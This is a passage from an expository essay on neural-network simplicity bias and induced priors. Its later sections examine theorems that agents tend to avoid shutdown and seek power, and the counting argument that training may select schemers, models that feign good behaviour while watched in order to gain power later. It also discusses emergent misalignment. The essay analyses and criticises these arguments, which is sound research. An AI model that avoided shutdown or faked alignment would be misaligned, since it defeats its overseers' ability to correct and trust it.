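Large networks also learn features, the quantities that hidden units compute from the input. In the wide-network limit behind the Gaussian-process approximation, features stay as random as they were at initialization. Suppose the correct label depends on one of 1,000 input bits. For a wide fully connected network with bits coded as −1 and +1, the kernel depends only on how many bits two inputs share, so agreement on the relevant bit hardly affects it. An ordinary network can enlarge its weights on that bit during training. Mingard and colleagues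 (2025) expect feature learning to be an important reason why networks outperform other methods on large datasets, though they consider its theory to be at an early stage. This limitation comes from the approximation rather than the definition of the prior, since the induced prior of a finite network includes parameter settings with useful features.

Only the first stage of training a language model starts from random weights. Developers pretrain the model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it from the pretrained weights.

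### The volume around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate how likely random initialization is to produce a network that behaves like a given trained one. They measure differences in behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks give the same output probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. A parameter setting belongs to the trained network's neighbourhood if the average divergence stays below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits), at every point on the straight line from the trained network to that setting. The network's local volume is the probability that a random initialization falls in this neighbourhood.

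Local volume resembles $P(f)$ but covers only one region of parameter space. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, for example, gives the same function at a different point. A layer of 1,000 units has about $10^{2568}$ orderings. That factor is negligible beside the numbers below, but other regions may contribute more.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by adapting a method for measuring basins from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They search along random directions, as Fan and colleagues did, for the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches the threshold. With a uniform prior and $N$ parameters, the volume is again proportional to the average of $r^N$. With a Gaussian prior, they instead integrate the Gaussian density along each direction.

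The average is correct in principle, but a feasible sample nearly always gives far too small a value. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with radii $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The distance to its surface in the direction of a unit vector $u$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{R_i^2},$$

because each $u_i^2$ is close to $1/N$ on average. The narrow axes dominate this sum, whereas the true volume depends on the product of all the radii. If half the radii are 10 and half are 0.1, the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 1, but a typical direction gives $r \approx 0.14$. With a million parameters, the estimate is then too small by a factor of about $10^{850{,}000}$. Rare directions close to the long axes make up the difference, and a few thousand samples will not find them.

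Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so it exceeds the true volume by a factor of $k$ with probability at most $1/k$. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat a larger estimate as a better one. They improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To find flat directions in large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser stores for every parameter. This method raised the estimates considerably, but nobody knows how far below the true volumes they still are.

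For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number, so a plain list of the weights would be a shorter description. Either the true volume is much larger, or training has moved many weights to values that are very unlikely at initialization. The threshold matters too. The volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power $N/2$, so raising it from 0.01 to 1 nat would remove about 31 million of the zeros.

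The volume hypothesis depends on how this volume compares with those of other networks that fit the data equally well, so the tiny probability doesn't count against it. Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the second, "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. It still fitted the ordinary training images but generalized worse, and its final local volume was smaller. Its volume was also smaller when they measured divergence only on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

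For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller of the two after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. In Pythia 31M, the volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the decline as the network learning more and so needing a longer description. A small volume can therefore mean that a network has learned a lot or that it has overfitted. Comparisons are most informative between networks with similar training losses.

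### Does volume decide the outcome?

Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strong volume hypothesis, which says that training samples from the posterior. One reason is that gradient descent, even in a simple bowl-shaped loss, shrinks the spread of parameters much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, so the resulting distribution doesn't match the posterior. They find it more plausible that training is fair between basins, meaning that the total probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it, however training distributes networks inside the region.

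They also propose a weaker condition. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions with low training loss, such as one where networks generalize well and one where they don't. Let $V$ be a region's probability at initialization, and let $D$ be the factor by which training raises that probability. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\frac{V_A}{V_B} + \ln\frac{D_A}{D_B}.$$

Under the strong hypothesis, the last term is zero for regions with equal loss. The weaker condition only requires the volume term to be larger than the last term. If $A$ has $10^{1000}$ times the volume of $B$ and training favours $B$ by a factor of $10^{200}$, a trained network is still $10^{800}$ times as likely to be in $A$.

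This version is much easier to believe, but it predicts only which region training ends up in, not how often training finds each function. It is also untested for these networks, because Scherlis and Belrose measured volumes but not the last term. They suggest estimating that term by tracing trained networks back to the initial parameters that lead to them.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, gives another measure of the space around a trained network. The theory covers models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a local minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

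$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description of the region. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, then $\lambda = 1$, and halving the tolerance halves the area. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$, and the area shrinks by only 16%. For an ordinary quadratic minimum in $N$ dimensions, $\lambda = N/2$, but redundant parameters make $\lambda$ smaller.

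The coefficient also determines how a Bayesian posterior trades loss against complexity. With $n$ training examples, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is, up to a constant and smaller terms,

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the training loss at the minimum. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 1,000 higher than another's. With a million examples, it has the larger weight if its loss is lower by more than about 0.014 nats per example. With a billion examples, a difference of 0.00002 is enough. More data therefore make the posterior more willing to accept a complicated solution.

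Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by repeatedly adding random noise to the trained network's parameters, while pulling them back towards their trained values, and recording how much the loss rises. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave a lower $\lambda$ and better test accuracy. The complexity of a trained network therefore depends on the optimiser's settings as well as the architecture.

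Local volume measures how much space a neighbourhood fills at a chosen threshold, whereas the learning coefficient measures how quickly that space shrinks as the threshold goes to zero. Two regions can have the same coefficient and very different volumes, because the coefficient leaves out the constant $c$. The coefficient also normally uses the loss, but Scherlis and Belrose use the divergence from the trained network and weight the space by the initialization distribution. They found an exponent of about $N/2$, the value for an ordinary bowl, which is higher than estimates of the learning coefficient. They suspect that their choice of cost function or their Gaussian prior explains the difference.

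In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress without raising the loss. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the coefficient to measure complexity in large models, but it doesn't show why training reached those models instead of others.

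### How much of the starting point survives training?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Mohua Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and compared the test accuracies of the trained networks. They call the gap between the best and worst average accuracy "initialization memory". The table gives this gap in percentage points for a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

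| Training method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

SGD with the lowest learning rate and batches of 128 fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. A standard, well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed the gap and gave the best accuracy, 94.2%.

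A model with two parameters shows how an effect of initialization can survive training. Let the output be $abx$ and the loss $(abx-y)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps can fit the data by adjusting the product $ab$, but it never changes $a^2-b^2$, because $a^2$ and $b^2$ change by equal amounts. Weight decay makes this difference shrink exponentially. Larger steps, noise from small batches and Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter also change it.

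The experiment by Das and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training rather than from the parameter-function map. Their networks use batch normalization, which, like layer normalization, rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying all the initial weights by the same number should therefore barely change the initial labels or the induced prior. It mainly changes training, because a step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. A trained network can be unaffected by the scale of its initial weights and still keep its architecture's bias toward simple functions. The tanh networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments would give a better test, because weight scale does change their prior.

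Some effects of random initialization last through training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) to untrained transformers. One model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same next token for up to 10.2% of the sequences, although its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Changing the random seed changed which token it predicted most often. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, whose most common prediction never exceeded 0.09%. Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through training strongly enough to distinguish models that differ only in their seed. But the biases could identify a model's seed without affecting which task it learns or how well it generalizes.

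None of these studies measured the induced prior of a current frontier model or tested whether it predicts what such a model computes after training. Pythia 31M is far smaller than any frontier model, and Das and colleagues leave language models to future work. Mingard and colleagues, whose Boolean experiments are among the best evidence that the prior matters, think that much of the recent progress in foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data, such as GPT-4) probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds. The case that the initial bias matters in frontier models is therefore an extrapolation from much smaller networks.

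### When the simple feature is the wrong one

A strong simplicity bias that survives training can still lead a network to the wrong function. If most photographs of water birds show water in the background, a classifier can do well by recognizing water, which may be easier than recognizing the bird. But it will fail on a water bird photographed on land. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues warned that a network can rely on a simple feature and ignore a more complex one that predicts the label more reliably. It can ignore the complex feature completely, as the ReLU networks did when they used the MNIST digit and not the CIFAR-10 photograph.

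Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will switch features. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for a predictor $p$ and $N$ training examples is

$$L(p) + N\,h(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and $h(p)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify each label, given its prediction. A complex predictor becomes the better choice once there are enough examples to repay its longer description:

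$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For example, if recognizing water takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while recognizing birds takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1, the switch comes at 5,000 examples.

They tested the account on MNIST digits, labelled by whether the digit was small or large. In the training data, the digit's colour and small patterns of pixels at the edge of the image also predicted the label, but both cues could fail on new data. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. In a second set of experiments, more data made them switch from the shape to the edge patterns, which predicted the training labels better but required memorizing many arbitrary patterns. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976,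 although real networks shifted gradually.

So more data can first stop a model from relying on a shortcut and later lead it to rely on a more complicated one. A simplicity bias protects against the complicated shortcut only while data are scarce. The same tradeoff appears in singular learning theory, where more data also reduce the relative penalty for complexity.

The high correlation doesn't show that the induced prior controls these choices. To measure $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up their extra prediction errors. A feature counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples, so the measure includes any bias of the optimiser. It predicts training well, but it can't separate the architecture's contribution from SGD's.

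### Which prior applies to fine-tuning?

Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining can shorten a predictor's description, because the network already contains some of what the predictor needs. A function that is complex for a random network may then be simple for a pretrained one. The natural replacement for the induced prior draws parameters from a distribution centred on the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

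$$P_{\text{ft}}(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\, \mathcal{N}(\theta;\, \theta_0, \sigma^2 I)\, d\theta.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how far the weights may move. The definition does not determine its value, and fine-tuning can move the weights further in some directions than in others.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled from such distributions around language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a higher share of random changes to the weights improved performance on a given task, and changes that helped with one task often hurt others. Gan and Isola then sampled up to 5,000 variants, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This guess-and-check method was competitive with standard fine-tuning methods, although it would be hopeless starting from random weights.

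In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but doubted the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some output tokens over others. With the same selection and voting, this raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. The gains therefore don't require a dense set of specialists near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola's measurements of individual variants still suggest that small weight changes are more often useful in larger models, but the success of the vote is weak evidence about the prior.

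Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, give more direct evidence that fine-tuning mostly uses abilities the model already has. They trained a single vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state for every input. Over 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that can respond differently to each input, gave the same improvement. A constant vector can't distinguish one input from another, so the pretrained model must do that. When they kept only the constant part of LoRA's changes, 85% of its gain on the tasks remained, but only 74% on arbitrary rules such as a letter cipher, which the model could not have learned beforehand.

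For one form of reinforcement learning, the pretrained model is a prior in an exact sense. Developers often reward a language model for good answers while penalizing its KL divergence from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

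where $\pi_0(x)$ is the pretrained model's probability of producing the text $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over its rival. If it was a million times less likely to begin with, it remains about 45 times less likely. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the answers with the highest reward, however unlikely they were before. This prior is over texts, not over functions, and the formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

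The solutions that are simple for a pretrained model can be surprising. When developers fine-tune a language model on narrowly harmful data, it sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and experts surveyed in advance failed to predict it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. One would expect this if the pretrained model shapes how the new behaviour spreads.

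The details of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths. When the lengths were equal, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

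## Is a uniform distribution over reward functions a guide to what trained agents do?

Some well-known arguments about future AI agents start from a distribution over goals rather than over network parameters. They show that most goals favour a certain kind of behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, and the conclusion is that a trained agent will probably behave that way. This follows only if training selects goals with roughly the probabilities that the distribution assigns them.

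### What the theorems prove

The arguments come from the theory of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. In each state of its environment, the agent chooses an action that leads to a new state. A policy is a function that gives an action for every state, and in modern systems a neural network usually computes it. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

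Suppose an agent can either stay, which leaves it in state A permanently, or move and then choose to remain permanently in B or C. Only the final state's reward matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three states. A gets the 10 in two of them and B or C gets it in the other four, so moving is optimal in four of the six. The same holds for any three different numbers. If the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so moving is optimal with probability 2/3.

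Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define "most reward functions" by this kind of count. They take any reward function, list every way of reassigning its values to the states, and count how many reassignments make each action optimal. Their proofs rely on swapping rewards between states. For example, swapping the rewards of A and B turns every reward function that makes staying optimal into a different one that makes moving optimal, so moving is optimal for at least as many reassignments as staying. The same argument works whenever the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, provided the agent can't reach the same states by a third route.

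These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than any one such state, if the agent has at least two other states it could stay in. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends at one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

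They define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from it over a distribution of reward functions, excluding the reward for the state itself. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, staying leads to a state with power 1/2, and moving leads to one with power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. But the action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their environments, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 instead of 2/3, yet it is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

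These theorems are about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues warn that they don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also acknowledge that their count weights every reassignment equally, although some are more likely in practice because designers try to choose good rewards.

### From rewards to parameters

The theorems concern a map from reward functions to optimal policies. A network instead maps parameters to policies, and random parameters need not give the same result as a uniform distribution over rewards. Suppose the agent's first choice depends on the sign of one random parameter whose distribution is symmetric around zero. The agent then moves with probability 1/2, even if moving leads to two final states and staying leads to one, because the parameter's distribution does not depend on where the actions lead.

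Neither 2/3 nor 1/2 describes an agent after training. Suppose developers train the agent in one maze of this form and then put it in another that it has never seen. Each maze has its own pair of actions, and the sign of one network output decides between them. The two outputs are jointly Gaussian before training, and training keeps only the networks that make the rewarded choice in the first maze. The chance of moving in the second maze then depends on how strongly the network's shared parameters tie the two outputs together:

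| Correlation between the two outputs | Moves in the new maze, if training rewarded moving | Moves in the new maze, if training rewarded staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separate parameters for each maze) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 (the same parameters for both) | 100% | 0% |

The middle row uses the second section's correlation for two bit strings that differ in half their positions, in a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Rewards matter in this example only through what the agent learned from them in the first maze. The number of final states still has no effect.

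### Procedures that rewards can redirect

Agents don't have to be optimal for a version of the theorems to hold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A procedure that uses a list of parameters $\theta$ to choose between two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving, is retargetable towards survival if rearranging the entries of $\theta$ can turn every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival. If there are $n$ such rearrangements and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among all the rearrangements of any given $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many lead to survival as to death.

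The parameters don't have to be rewards. In one example, the parameter has six possible values. One value makes Pac-Man die and the other five make him survive, so the procedure is retargetable with $n = 5$. A procedure that chooses death for every parameter value isn't retargetable.

The direction of the tendency depends on what the parameters represent. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first actions, and suppose the player dies unless the first action is to go down. If the parameters are rewards for final outcomes, going down is best under most settings, because survival leads to more outcomes. If the parameters are values attached directly to the five actions, another action has the highest value in four fifths of the settings, and the player dies. A randomly initialized policy network resembles the second case, since it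 has one output per action. If the weights into each output come from the same distribution, all five actions are equally likely to score highest. The theorem therefore applies to network parameters too, but it implies that the untrained agent usually dies.

Turner and Tadepalli expect training to reverse this, because a good training method is retargetable, meaning that developers can direct an agent to many different outcomes by changing the reward. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the reward. A method that explores three more rooms finds a sword as well as the key in the first room. If the agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the rewards for the two items makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable methods will be more retargetable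 and will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

That account of how capability matters is plausible, but developers don't pick a reward by shuffling its values, and the proportion of shuffled rewards that favour leaving the room isn't the probability that the next agent will leave it. If every observation has the same reward, the reward gives no guidance, and Turner and Tadepalli expect the method's inductive bias, its built-in preference among policies, to produce agents that stay in the first room.

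A separate argument by Turner weakens the link further. Reward determines how a network's parameters change during training, but this doesn't ensure that the trained network will try to maximize reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this argument as a general caution against inferring what trained policies do from theorems about optimal ones, and calls it an open question whether frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

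### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the most direct attempt to bring training into the theory. It assumes that the agent learns a reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that every such function is equally likely. The learned function need not be the one used in training.

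They then place the agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue, but can't return to any state it saw in training. All rewards are at least zero, and the agent values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Suppose that shutting down is optimal for some reward function that fits the training data. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it could repeatedly collect the reward of any state it can keep revisiting. The shutdown state must therefore have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping its reward with that of one of those states makes continuing optimal. The swap involves only unseen states, so the new reward function fits the training data as well as the old one did. If there are $n$ states that the agent could keep revisiting, every reward function that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour continuing, and the agent avoids shutdown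 with a probability of at least $n/(n+1)$, which is 99% for 99 states.

A simplicity bias would change this number, because it would make some of the swapped functions less likely than others. Suppose a swap can make a reward function at most $c$ times less likely. The counterparts of each function that favours shutdown then have at least $n/c$ times its probability in total, so

$$\frac{P(\text{continue})}{P(\text{shut down})} \ge \frac{n}{c}.$$

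With $n = 99$ and $c = 10$, the agent still continues with a probability of at least 91%. But if the functions that favour shutdown have descriptions ten bits shorter than their counterparts, and each bit halves the probability, then $c$ is 1,024 and the guarantee drops to 9%. The bias could equally favour continuing. The theorem is robust to a mild preference among goals but not to an exponential one. The induced priors measured for many networks give simple functions exponentially more probability than complex ones.

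*The Veto Variable* notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it still relies on an idealization, since it replaces the assumption of optimality with one about goals compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax some assumptions, including that the goal is chosen at random.

### What the CoinRun agents learned

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their set of goals with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still ran skilfully to the right end and often missed the coin.

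Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit the training data perfectly. So does any goal that agrees with them in training, whatever rewards it assigns elsewhere. Suppose that in a new level the agent could settle in 100 places, including the coin's position and the right end, and that their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Each place then has a 1% chance of being the best, so 98% of agents would go to neither the coin nor the right end. Real agents don't do this, and the uniform distribution fails here for the same reason as the unbiased learner in the first section.

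Further experiments show that a little data can change the outcome. In the 2021 experiments, the agents went for the coin more often when its position varied more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training data was also consistent with countless goals that treat a coin on the left differently from one on the right.

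Both results fit a preference for simple rules. "Go right" is enough when the coin never moves, and "go to the coin" is simpler than a rule with exceptions for places that never had a coin in training. Reinforcement could also explain the habit of going right, because an agent that moves right through every level is reinforced for it at almost every step but touches the coin only once per episode. The experiments compare what agents do and don't measure how much parameter space each policy fills, so they can't separate the induced prior from the effects of the training method.

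However, Krakovna and Kramar predict only that the agent will avoid being shut down, not which goal it will learn. An agent that wants to reach any of the 100 places has a reason to avoid being shut down on the way, and this includes agents with the goals that real agents seem to have learned. So their conclusion could be right even if the distribution over goals is wrong. But it does require the agent to steer towards an outcome, because an agent with only a habit of going right would run into an off switch in its path.

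### Simplicity bias in policies

Some direct evidence of simplicity bias in reinforcement-learning networks comes from *SimBa* (2024), which presents a network design meant to let agents benefit from more parameters. *SimBa* measured the simplicity of untrained networks with the kind of Fourier analysis that Teney and colleagues used, averaging over 100 random initializations. Residual connections and layer normalization each made the initial functions simpler, and using both made them simpler still. On difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, designs with higher simplicity scores also earned higher rewards.

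This extends the evidence for an architectural bias beyond classifiers, but it doesn't show that simplicity caused the better results, because residual connections and normalization also make large networks easier to train. The scores also don't show which goal an agent will pursue when training leaves several possible, since the reward in these tasks measures how well the agent does what it was trained to do.

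The bias applies to policies, not to reward functions. The rule "1 for winning at chess, 0 otherwise" is a very short reward function, but its optimal policy is extremely complex. The policy "always go right" is about as simple as a policy can be, and it is optimal for a huge number of reward functions, many of them complicated. A simplicity-weighted distribution over reward functions would therefore not reproduce the induced prior over policies either. If the bias is strong enough to favour constant policies, the agent takes the same action in every state, and whether it avoids shutdown depends only on what that action does.

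### What different goals have in common

Defenders of the power-seeking argument can drop the uniform distribution and keep much of the conclusion. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power, so we may not need to know which one it has learned. It adds that training would reinforce such goals, because an agent that expects to be penalized for bad behaviour will behave well while people are watching. This second claim belongs with the counting arguments about hidden motives.

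In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more general and more cautious defence. He assumes only that the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function over final outcomes, not that it collects rewards step by step. He represents ignorance about that function by treating all outcomes alike and ruling nothing out. Under these conditions power is useful for most final goals, but he also proves that many choices can't be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals. For example, if one action leads to a choice between B and C and another to a choice between D and E, counting options gives no reason to expect either action. Tarsney thinks power is more useful for predicting an agent's choices when the agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

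A change to the stay-or-move example shows why that case is different. Suppose an agent that moves can choose between A, B and C. Moving then offers everything that staying does, so it is at least as good for every reward function, unless the extra step reduces the reward. This holds for any distribution over goals, so a simplicity bias among goals cannot reverse it. The same reasoning applies to shutdown if the agent can easily switch itself off later. This is the strongest part of the defence because it covers nearly all goals, not just most of them. But it still assumes that the trained network has a goal and plans well enough to notice the extra options.

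Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not seek power even if power would serve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would favour something else. He suggests that the theorems might instead be about the agents that slightly different training would have produced. In that case we need to know which changes in values a small change in training can cause, and we can't learn that by counting rearrangements.

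His other main objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If A in the original stay-or-move example became 98 separate states that the agent could choose among, the probability that moving is optimal would be only 2%. Thorstad argues that defenders must either accept that agents will tend to enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to avoid, or say that a sophisticated agent would value all its states about equally, in which case the number of states was never a good guide. Which distribution counts as uniform thus depends on how one divides the world into states before assigning rewards.

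For neural networks, the second answer is more plausible. Networks share parameters between states and tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so they are unlikely to learn 98 unrelated values for 98 ways of counting sheep. Because of this sharing, an agent's values in new situations likely depend on what it learned in training, whereas the uniform distribution over training-compatible rewards assumes they are independent of it.

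## Does the simplicity bias defeat counting arguments about scheming?

The theorems about power count reward functions, and a related argument counts the motives that could lie behind good behaviour in training. Scheming means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose a model wants there to be as much hydrogen as possible in the long run, and understands that its developers would change it if they knew. It has a reason to give the answers they reward until it is free to act. In training, it looks just like a model that wants to give good answers.

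### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets out the case for expecting such models in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023):

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It might want what the developers intended, or reward itself, or something that coincides with reward throughout training.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of activity over which training hands out reward. Whatever it wants in the long run, earning reward now helps it get there.
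3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The second premise holds only if scheming works. If training will replace the model's goal anyway, behaving well now won't help achieve that goal later. The argument also depends on the model having goals and understanding that it is in training. Carlsmith's estimates are for goal-directed models trained on long, varied tasks.

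Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because SGD might favour one kind of model over the other regardless of how many there are of each. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version isn't especially principled.

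### The same count predicts overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the blog AI Optimists. They apply the same form of argument to overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while one that overfits can do anything on unseen inputs. So more networks overfit than generalize, and we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

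Their example is adding two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. The training set has 992 pairs. Of the functions that fit it, the share that get more than half of the remaining pairs right is roughly $10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet networks trained on this task generalize. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training set but fail on most other pairs, since researchers have trained poisoned networks that compute such functions.

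The calculation replaces SGD with the unbiased learner from the first section. So if the counting argument for scheming depends on a uniform distribution over functions, the experiments on simplicity bias defeat it.

Belrose and Pope draw the more general lesson that we should reject the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. If we apply the principle to the orientations of a falling die, we should expect dice to often land balanced on a corner.

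The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle to variables that explain the others. That could rescue the argument for scheming if a network had a separate slot for its goal and the slot's contents explained its behaviour. We could then count goals without counting behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope don't expect networks to have such a slot. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep knowledge that is irrelevant to its present goal, and training a whole network for its task is usually more efficient. They expect a collection of habits triggered by context, which may or may not be useful to describe as a goal.

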